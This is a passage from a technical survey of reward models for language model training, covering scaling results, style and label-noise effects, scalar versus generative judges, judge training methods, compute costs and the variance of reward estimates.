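Bai and colleagues found good calibration on held-out pairs. They grouped the pairs by the gap between the two scores and compared the accuracy in each group with the sigmoid of the gap.

When they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They think this is because good responses are harder to tell apart and the training data contained few of them. Two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, so even a perfectly calibrated model would be less accurate on these pairs. The fall in accuracy is therefore not in itself evidence of bad calibration, but it does mean that an average accuracy of 72% overstates how well the model compares two good responses.

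### Why a power law in loss can mean a small gain in accuracy

More recent studies of scale often report the Bradley-Terry loss instead of accuracy, and their results look more impressive. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called POLAR, which first trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses come from the same language model. Each training example has a prompt, two responses from one model and one response from another. The reward model scores a candidate response against a reference response, and training raises the score when both come from the same model. This stage needs no human labels. In a second stage, people rank three responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference.

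Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first stage and fitted the validation loss $L$ to the number of parameters $N$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.989$), but the exponent is small. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.0425} = 0.907$, a reduction of about 9%, and doubling it reduces the loss by about 3%. A similar fit against training compute has an exponent of −0.0342, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 8%. The loss falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but each step down requires a much larger model.

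A lower loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly, all with a gap of 1. Its average loss is $0.8 \times 0.313 + 0.2 \times 1.313 = 0.51$. If a larger model halves the gap on the 20 wrong pairs, the loss falls by 13% to 0.45, a larger reduction than POLAR gets from ten times the parameters. Accuracy is still 80%, because it changes only when a gap crosses zero, and every pair here keeps its order.

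The loss can even rise while accuracy stays the same. Doubling all the gaps in this example would make the model more confident in both its 80 correct answers and its 20 wrong ones, and the loss would rise from 0.51 to 0.53.

When a calibrated model is equally sure about every pair, we can calculate its accuracy from its loss. The POLAR fit gives a loss of 0.41 at 100 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion. In this simple case, those losses correspond to accuracies of 85.7% and 87.7%, so ten times the parameters would add two percentage points. Noise in human labels would make the measured gain even smaller.

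POLAR's power law also describes a different task from the model's final use. The loss measures how well a model tells language models apart, and improvement on that task may carry over only partly to predicting human preferences. After the second stage, Dou and colleagues found that reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on human preference tests. On science and engineering questions, the larger POLAR model scored 81.0% and the smaller one about 1.3 points less, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. The two POLAR models differed more clearly when used as rewards for training a policy.

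Both POLAR models also beat a reward model with 72 billion parameters, but this comparison did not isolate the effect of size, because POLAR is given a good reference response for every prompt. Dou and colleagues tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts and reported whichever result was better, but those models had not learned to use a reference.

### Fifteen million forum votes

The 72-billion-parameter model in that comparison came from the largest published experiment on reward model size. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models improve predictably with size and data, as language models do when they learn to predict text. Crowdworkers could not supply enough comparisons for this test, so *WorldPM* used votes from public forums. For each question, it took two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with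 the higher net vote as preferred.

Wang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Training on StackExchange, where people answer technical and professional questions, gave a RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so a lot of what the model learned from votes on mathematics applied to other subjects. They then collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once.

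The researchers tracked the loss on three kinds of test during training. In the adversarial tests, the worse response looks good but contains an inserted error, is incomplete or does not answer the question. The objective tests cover code, mathematics, factual knowledge and precise instructions, so they could check each response against a known answer or rule. The subjective tests use the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators (in the HelpSteer2 dataset) or GPT-4.

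| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Objective (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Slight improvement on two sets, higher loss on harder ones such as GPQA | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | No fall in loss | No fall in loss | No fall in loss, and about equal to the 7-billion model |

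The adversarial results suggest that some well-known weaknesses of reward models, such as a preference for fluent but wrong answers, come partly from too little training data. On the objective tests, data helped much more when the model was large. Wang and colleagues call this emergence. A simpler explanation is that a model has to know some chemistry to tell which of two chemistry answers is right, and it can't learn all the facts it lacks from forum votes. The experiment tested only three sizes, so it cannot show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the improvement begins, or whether it begins suddenly.

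Wang and colleagues also describe a "moment of epiphany" at about 12.6 million pairs, when the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped and its gradients briefly spiked. They believe the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but one sudden drop in one training run is weak evidence for this.

### Style preference or label noise

Wang and colleagues think that the subjective results are flat because the larger models stop relying on style while the people and models who label the tests do not. StackExchange voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the reward models exaggerated this tendency very early in training, when they were right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group of pairs and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data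 on the second. Larger models also depended less on length. This improvement would lower measured accuracy on a test whose labelers favor length for its own sake.

To check this, the researchers adjusted for length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They predicted each label from a weighted sum of the reward gap and the differences in these style features, choosing the weights that best fitted the labels. Ignoring style then doesn't lower a reward model's accuracy, because the formula accounts for style separately. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Chatbot Arena choices better than the 7-billion one, but was still slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's labels.

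Label noise is an alternative explanation, which Wang and colleagues mention. Noise shrinks the measured differences between models, and the objective tests have little of it because the researchers could check the answers, so it could explain part of the contrast.

But noise cannot be the only thing that limited the larger model on Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for length and formatting does not correct random errors in the labels, yet it revealed an advantage for the larger model. The labels must therefore contain information about quality that the larger model captured better and that style had hidden.

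Wang and colleagues then used three preference datasets to train both the ordinary Qwen models and the models already trained on forum votes. This gives another way to test whether noise set the limit. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy after training on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and on 800,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection. In each cell, the first number is for 7 billion parameters and the second for 72 billion.

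| Test | 7,000 pairs | Forum votes, then 7,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 63.3 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 66.7 | 66.2 → 68.1 |
| Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 | 74.3 → 77.8 | 77.0 → 78.5 | 78.7 → 79.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 → 70.2 | 66.5 → 75.0 | 68.0 → 79.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 → 69.9 | 71.6 → 77.2 | 79.0 → 79.4 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 → 70.5 | 73.6 → 78.8 | 75.1 → 82.3 |
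| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 → 83.1 | 86.6 → 89.8 | 83.4 → 87.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 → 69.4 | 74.0 → 70.3 | 62.9 → 60.5 |

On Chatbot Arena choices, a larger dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost three points, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 68.1%, so the labels clearly allow accuracy above 63%. In all three columns, about ten times the parameters added 1.5 to 2 points on this test, close to the 1.6 points in the Bai fit for a different set of human choices. Wang and colleagues report no trend with size on subjective tests, but those models were trained only on forum votes. When the training data resemble the test more closely, size gives the same small gain as in 2022.

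The gains are much larger on factual knowledge, at 7 to 11 points. On mathematics and code, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one after training on 7,000 pairs, but 5 or 6 points better when both were first trained on forum votes. Its additional knowledge apparently helped little on these tests until it had been trained on enough comparisons. On harmlessness, the larger model did worse in every column.

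Style doesn't fully explain the results either. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed detailed guidelines, more forum data did not help, and adjusting for style hardly changed the results. Disagreement is a more plausible reason there, since annotators were divided on about a quarter of the pairs. Even after the adjustment, scores did not improve on any of the three subjective tests as the models trained on more votes. Wang and colleagues call this an open question, but they suspect that forum voters and the people who label benchmarks differ on more than length and formatting.

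An experiment with AI judges supports that suspicion. Wang and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, then scored the winners on two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers and to reason before deciding, the results kept improving until the reward model had been trained on about 10 million forum pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is instructed only to pick the better output, the largest model did best after 0.6 million. Different judging standards would produce such different trends more easily than random errors by the judges would.

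The best explanation is that a mismatch of standards hid the benefit of size on Chatbot Arena and that label noise made all the differences smaller. Collecting many independent labels for each pair would test this more directly. If noise were the main limit, larger models should be more accurate than smaller ones on the pairs where almost everyone agrees.

### Reward models trained without human labels

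Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used no human judgements, not even forum votes, only raw web text about mathematics. They cut the text into passages and split each passage in two. The first part is the prompt, its true continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of other passages in the same batch are the rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages gives $32 \times 31 = 992$ comparisons. The reward model learns from these with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a small penalty on extreme scores.

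Training on 11 million tokens, a tiny amount for language model training, raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which the training text did not cover. These are the highest gains at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate what a developer would get without using the benchmark to decide when to stop. The model also started from a low score, and its final score was 36.2, compared with roughly 25 for picking one of four responses at random.

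The gain depended on how difficult the comparisons were. When Fan and colleagues split the text only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that their procedure for keeping sentences whole discarded many passages, so the ones left in a batch came from unrelated pages, and the model could reject a wrong continuation by its topic alone. When they allowed splits in the middle of a sentence, many wrong continuations came from the same page as the right one, so the model had to follow the argument to tell them apart. This is presumably closer to what it must do to compare two answers to a question.

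Fan and colleagues show steady improvement with more text, but they did not fit a law for the number of parameters. They did apply the method to four starting models, with these scores on RewardBench 2:

| Starting model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 billion | 33.2 |
| Llama | 3 billion | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, trained to follow instructions | 3 billion | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, trained to follow instructions | 7 billion | 57.0 |

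The starting models in the table differ in their earlier training as well as in size, so the large effect that size appears to have may be partly due to that training. The two models with 3 billion parameters differ by 10 points, more than three times the gain from tripling the size of the Llama model.

### Comparing released models

The same problem affects any ranking of published reward models by size. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that among the scalar reward models from InternLM2 and Skywork, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than those with 20 or 27 billion. *RewardBench* (2024) included two families of DPO models, each trained on a fixed dataset. Scores on its benchmark rose clearly with size in the family based on Llama 2 and less regularly in the one based on Qwen 1.5. *RewardBench* says the Qwen models probably had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of data.

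*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) measured how much the starting model matters when size is nearly constant. The researchers trained reward models from many language models and sorted them into three groups: under 3 billion parameters, 3 to 6 billion, and above 6 billion. They compared the models in each group with a Llama 3 model, the usual default. Most did not beat it, but a few did, by as much as 14% on RewardBench. A developer with a fixed computing budget may therefore improve accuracy more by trying several starting models of the same size than by moving to a larger one.

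## Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a number, while a generative reward model gives its judgement as text, sometimes after long reasoning. Both can be built on the same language model, but the choice between them affects how well the reward model handles unfamiliar responses and can change the compute needed for a judgement by a factor of more than 200.

### Four ways to compute a reward

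The earlier election question illustrates each method. Response A admits ignorance, and response B is fluent but gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The scores and probabilities in this example are invented.

A scalar reward model reads the prompt followed by response A. At the last token, the network represents the text as several thousand numbers. An added linear layer, the scalar head, multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results to produce a score, such as −0.5. The same calculation for response B gives 0.5. The model processes each response separately and generates no text, so it has to detect the wrong number of electors within one pass through the network.

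An answer-only judge reads the prompt, both responses and an instruction to name the better one. The language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If "A" gets 0.36 and "B" gets 0.54, with the other 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing by 0.90 gives A a 40% chance and B a 60% chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward is then higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. A judge can also score one response at a time. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Both methods compute rewards directly from the token probabilities, without sampling.

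A thinking judge writes out reasoning before its verdict. It might recall that there are 538 electors, work out that response B confuses the total with the number needed to win, and choose A. The reward could then be 1 for A and 0 for B. On another run, it might not check the number at all and choose B. The judge's overall chance of choosing A is an average over everything it might write:

$$P(\text{A} \mid x, y_A, y_B) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y_A, y_B)\,P(\text{A} \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)$$

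where $z$ is one possible piece of reasoning. Nobody can add up every $z$, so developers sample one or a few.

A judge can also write a score for each response, often with a rubric. For the election question, it might list factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty as criteria, discuss both responses under each, and give A 5 out of 10 and B 3. A program then extracts the numbers. Whole-number scores often tie. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes finer distinctions by using the probability of every possible rating instead of one written rating. If A's rating is equally likely to be 5 or 6, and B's is 4 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, then A's is higher with probability 0.6, B's is higher with probability 0.2, and they tie with probability 0.2.

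### Pairwise judging and position bias

A pointwise judge scores each response separately, and a pairwise judge compares two. Let $g(y_1,y_2)$ be the log-odds that a judge prefers the response shown first. A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has $g(y_1,y_2)=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$, where $r$ is the score it gives a response. A pairwise judge has no such restriction, so it can represent circular preferences, for instance. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) count this freedom as an advantage in *Generative Reward Models*.

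But a pairwise judge also need not satisfy $g(y_1,y_2) = -g(y_2,y_1)$, so its verdict may change when the responses swap places, which is called position bias. Suppose the content of the responses favors A by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge adds 1 for whichever response comes first. With A first, the judge gives A a probability of $\sigma(1.5)=82\%$. With A second, the probability is $\sigma(-0.5)=38\%$, and the judge picks B. Averaging the two log-odds for A recovers 0.5. Judging both orders doubles the compute and only removes bias that depends on position, so a bias toward long answers would remain.

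If the judge gives only a verdict, developers can compare the verdicts from the two orders. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. They also tried to remove the bias through training, with a bonus for thinking judges whose majority verdicts were right in both orders. The bonus had almost no effect, because it doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 both give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

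### From pairwise verdicts to rewards for a group

DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected response, so a single pairwise verdict is enough, but GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. One solution is to compare each response with a fixed reference answer. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) does this with a judge that can answer A, B or tie. A response gets a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Another solution is to compare every response with every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ responses, or 120 for a group of 16. A knockout tournament reduces this to roughly $n \log n$, according to *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

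Nvidia compared responses in a circle when training Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model released in 2025. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. A thinking judge with 235 billion parameters compared the first response with the second, the second with the third, and so on, then the last with the first. This gave 16 pairs, with each response in two of them. The judge compared each pair in both orders, making 32 judgements. Comparing all possible pairs in both orders would have taken 240.

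In each comparison, the judge first reasoned about both responses. It then gave each one a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranked the pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two helpfulness scores were equal, the ranking $s_r$ broke the tie:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

Each response's reward was the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The table applies this to an invented group of four responses to the election question, showing one judgement per pair for simplicity. Response C explains the system correctly, and response D is correct but leaves out a lot.

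| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Scores after the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 |
| B and C | 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 and 5 |
| C and D | 4 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| D and A | 4 and 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |

The rewards are 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 4.75 for C and 3.75 for D. Their mean is 3.125 and their standard deviation 1.23, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.51, −1.32, 1.32 and 0.51.

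The circle saves a lot of computation, but a response's reward depends partly on its neighbors. In the table, B scores 2 next to A and only 1 next to C. A mediocre response between two bad ones could get too high a reward.

Nvidia also found that the policy's responses quickly grew longer during training. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge never saw. Nvidia added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

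### Training objectives

Scalar reward models learn from the Bradley-Terry loss. An answer-only judge learns from the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, where the only token to predict is the correct verdict $I^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\log \pi(I^* \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

If the model puts all its probability on the two possible verdicts and the first response is better, this equals $-\log\sigma(g)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with $g$ in place of the difference between two rewards. The two kinds of model can therefore learn from the same records with almost the same loss. Unlike a scalar reward model, the answer-only judge reads both responses together and uses an output layer that is already trained, whereas a scalar head has to learn its weights from the comparisons.

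Training a thinking judge is harder, because most preference datasets record which response people chose but not why. A judge can imitate reasoning written by people or other models, or it can learn from its own. In reinforcement learning on verdict correctness, the judge is itself the policy being trained. It writes several judgements of the same pair and gets a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 for each that doesn't. If six of eight verdicts match, GRPO gives those six an advantage of 0.58 each and the other two −1.73. If all eight match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

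Nvidia's judge wrote two helpfulness scores and a ranking, and got partial credit for numbers close to the labels. Its reward was the negative of the summed absolute differences between the three numbers and their labels, with a further 10 points deducted for output in the wrong format. For example, if the judge wrote helpfulness scores of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3, and the labels were 4, 2 and 2, its reward would be −2.

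### Constitutional AI's labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, used a language model's judgments as training labels for a scalar reward model. The researchers showed the labeling model two responses and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. They normalized its probabilities for the two responses and used the result as a soft label. A label of 0.7 trains the reward model to predict a 70% preference. Soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

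The researchers also tried letting the labeling model reason before giving its verdict. The reasoning $z$ usually stated which option was better, so $P(\text{A} \mid z)$ in the sum above was usually close to 0 or 1. A single sample of reasoning therefore doesn't show how often the model would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6. Policies trained with such labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.41, helped more. But clamping does not recover the lost information about how close each comparison was, because almost every pair gets a label of 40% or 60%. The final policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained on labels produced without reasoning.

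### Training judges to reason

Mahan and colleagues trained a thinking judge on preference data. They had it reason about pairs with known labels, then trained it on only the reasoning that led to the right verdict. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI-labeled comparisons, was 67.4%, about the same as before training. When they instead used DPO, with reasoning that led to the right verdict as the chosen response and reasoning that led to the wrong verdict as the rejected response, accuracy rose to 73.9%.

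Raychev and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 60.7% after training on its own successful reasoning, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after GRPO. Training on successes alone mostly reinforces what the judge already does, while DPO and GRPO also make failed reasoning less likely.

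A judge guessing between two verdicts is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model that wrote their training rationales a correct solution for comparison, then kept the rationales that reached the right verdict. The trained judge did not see the solution.

In 2025 several groups turned to reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It writes principles that suit the question, critiques each response, and then scores each from 1 to 10.

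The judge's training has two stages. In the first, which teaches the format, a model judges each example several times, and the developers discard wrong judgements and examples on which every judgement is right. For difficult examples, they sometimes tell the model which response is best and keep its explanation, although these explanations sometimes take shortcuts. In the second stage, the judge trains with GRPO. It gets a reward of 1 if it scores the best response strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The finished judge averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, and 67.5% without the written principles. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7% even without the filtered critiques from the first stage.

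RM-R1 and J1, also from 2025, use reinforcement learning too. According to Song and colleagues, RM-R1 treats preference learning as a task with a checkable answer, and J1 trains on several tasks at once, including scoring single responses. The starting model may matter a great deal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a generative reward model from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed, but training one from a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering worked.

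Work from 2026 addresses two weaknesses of these judges. One is that rewarding correct verdicts also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a judge finds the decisive flaw with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses with even odds. Its accuracy is $(1+q)/2$, and the share of its correct verdicts that are guesses is $(1-q)/(1+q)$. At 80% accuracy, that share is 25%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones. Critiques were flawed even though the verdict was right in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. These figures may be too high, because a judge is marked wrong for finding a valid fault that the human did not mention. Adding a reward for critiques that matched the main points of the human ones made two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters,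 more accurate on held-out pairs than rewarding verdicts alone.

The other weakness is the compute needed to compare responses in pairs. Song and colleagues use ordinary pairwise labels to train a judge that scores one response at a time. The judge samples several scores each for the chosen and rejected responses. Each score $s_i$ for the chosen response gets a reward equal to the average of $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ over the rejected response's scores $s_j$. For example, if the rejected response's scores are 5 and 8, a score of 7 for the chosen response gets a reward of $(0.88+0.27)/2=0.57$. The trained judge makes one judgement per response instead of one per pair.

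### Comparisons with the same base model

Mahan and colleagues compared forms of reward model by training each from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. They used either UltraFeedback or UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning about mathematics, code and logic. The table shows accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on RewardBench.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
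|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Answer-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Thinking judge, untrained | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Thinking judge, trained with DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The scalar model matched or beat the thinking judge on pairs like those in training, but did worse on unfamiliar pairs. After training on UltraInteract, it scored below chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, presumably because it had learned features that marked good answers in UltraInteract but bad ones in RewardBench.

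However, the thinking judge's scores are majority votes over 32 samples. After training on UltraFeedback, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single sample would score about 78%, slightly below the answer-only judge. The gain in that experiment may therefore have come from repeated sampling. After training on UltraInteract, voting added 4.9 points. Subtracting that from the thinking judge's score leaves about 82%, still well above 70.8%, so reasoning made a clear difference in that experiment.

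Liu and colleagues also compared different forms of reward model, each based on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and trained on all the DeepSeek-GRM data it could use. One, a hybrid, writes a critique and then applies a scalar head. The PPE benchmark has two parts, one of human choices from Chatbot Arena and one of answers that a program can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

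| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE, human choices | PPE, checkable answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then scalar head | 82.0 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Critique, then written scores (DeepSeek-GRM) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |

The averages are close, but the scalar model was better on both parts of PPE and much worse on RMB. Ties between whole-number scores could have hurt DeepSeek-GRM on PPE, but summing the scores from 32 samples, which breaks most ties, raised its result on checkable answers only to 60.4%. A short critique from a model with little training in reasoning does not seem to be enough to find a mistake in a difficult solution.

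Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model that can either name the better of two responses immediately, like an answer-only judge, or reason first. They started from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 20,000 comparisons. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model in the table below was trained from the same base model on about a thousand times as much preference data. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small differences in content and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests whether it recognizes factually and logically correct answers to hard questions.

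| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Verdict after reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork scalar model | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

With the same data, reasoning added between 4 and 8 points. When the scalar model was trained on far more data, it did slightly better than the thinking judge on two of the three benchmarks. Reasoning seems to make up for a shortage of labels, and RM-Bench was the only benchmark where it produced a gain that the extra labels did not.

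On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 25.7% of the verdicts but turned 18.1% from right to wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes overthinks. But if the errors with and without reasoning were completely unrelated, the same accuracies would produce almost the same shares (25.6% and 18.0%), so the figures don't show that immediate verdicts are better for any particular kind of question.

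### Correctness and taste

Reasoning should help most when a judge can work out the answer. In one problem from Zhang and colleagues, Hulu and Disney Plus cost \$10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. A wrong solution used \$10 as the price of the pair. The scalar model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The thinking judge calculated the price of the pair as \$16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 samples.

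Zhang and colleagues trained judges with 9 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and used them to select the best of 32 solutions to harder problems. Compared with a scalar model, a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict raised the share of correct answers from 90.6% to 91.1% in elementary mathematics, from 53.0% to 56.1% in college mathematics and from 50.0% to 53.5% in abstract algebra. The reasoning judge had also learned from written explanations of mistakes, which the scalar model never saw. A judge that gave only a verdict did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so the gain came from the reasoning and the explanations, not from using a verdict token.

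The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker on questions of taste. Song and colleagues report that J1 with 32 billion parameters scored 76.8% on PPE's checkable answers, ten points above DeepSeek's scalar model. On PPE's human choices it scored 66.8%, slightly below the scalar model's 68.3%. The two models differ in base model and data, so this result is only suggestive, but the scalar model also scored higher on human choices in DeepSeek's own comparison. Label noise could hide a small advantage for reasoning on human choices, but random errors alone would not put the scalar model ahead.

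People's reasons for their choices may contain information about their taste that the choices alone don't. In *Think-RM* (2025), judges trained on human-written rationales reached 81% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, compared with 76% for those trained on model-written ones. On pairs from a related dataset, both reached 72%. The judges trained on human rationales may have learned what one group of annotators cared about, which was less useful for predicting another group's choices.

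Creative writing looks like an exception, because thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at all five sizes that Raychev and colleagues tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used LitBench, a dataset of pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. But the test labels came from an answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. So the experiment shows that reasoning helped smaller judges predict the verdicts of a larger model, but not necessarily those of readers. The thinking judges were also trained differently, with GRPO rather than supervised verdicts. Policies trained with these answer-only judges usually did better than policies trained with the thinking judges.

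Safety falls between correctness and taste, because a judge can apply a written standard even when the answer can't be calculated. After training on UltraFeedback, Mahan and colleagues' thinking judge scored 91.0% on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 81.8% for the best model without reasoning.

### Cost per judgement

Wu and colleagues timed both modes of their model on a single GPU, one pair at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give one after reasoning, about 230 times as long. A scalar reward model should take about as long as the immediate verdict, since it also needs only one pass over each text.

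The time spent on judgements adds up quickly in reinforcement learning. Nvidia's setup used 128 prompts per training step and 32 judgements per prompt, or 4,096 judgements per step. At the speeds above, one GPU making them one at a time would need 8 minutes for immediate verdicts and 31 hours for verdicts with reasoning. Real systems run many judgements in parallel, which shortens both times and probably narrows the ratio, because a GPU that generates one text at a time leaves much of its capacity unused.

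Wu and colleagues reduce computation by having the model reason only about uncertain pairs. The model first computes the probabilities of the verdict tokens A and B and measures the gap between them, which would be 0.18 for the earlier probabilities of 0.36 and 0.54. It also measures how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens, since a large amount suggests that the model is unsure how to answer. If both measures indicate more uncertainty than is typical for correct verdicts in the training data, the model reasons about the pair. Otherwise, it keeps the immediate verdict.

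This hybrid averaged 84.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% when the model always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It kept the immediate verdict for 39% of pairs, and 3.8% of those verdicts were wrong. The average time per pair fell by 27%. It fell by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident enough to skip the reasoning.

The method depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If the immediate verdict strongly favors response B because it is fluent, the judge never checks the number of electors.

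## How much reward estimates vary between models and between samples

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the variance of the reward estimate, and averaging several runs of a generative reward model reduces sampling noise. Both methods help less when the models or runs share more of their error.

### Estimate variance, sampling noise and shared error

Suppose a developer trains several reward models in the same way, changing only the random choices in training, and runs each of them several times on the same response. The reward from run $j$ of model $m$ is

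$$r_{m,j} = r_G + b + e_m + u_{m,j}$$

where $r_G$ is the gold reward and $b$ is the shared error, which every model makes. The term $e_m$ is model $m$'s own deviation and averages zero over models. The term $u_{m,j}$ is the deviation of a single run and averages zero over runs. Estimate variance is the variance of $e_m$, written $s^2$, and sampling noise is the variance of $u_{m,j}$, written $t^2$. For a scalar reward model, $t^2$ is zero.

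The expected squared error of a single run is $b^2+s^2+t^2$. Averaging $n$ runs from each of $k$ independent models reduces it to

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}+\frac{t^2}{kn}$$

If each of the three parts equals 1, a single run has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging 100 runs of one judge reduces this to 2.01, while averaging ten runs from each of ten judges reduces it to 1.11. More averaging can't bring it below 1.

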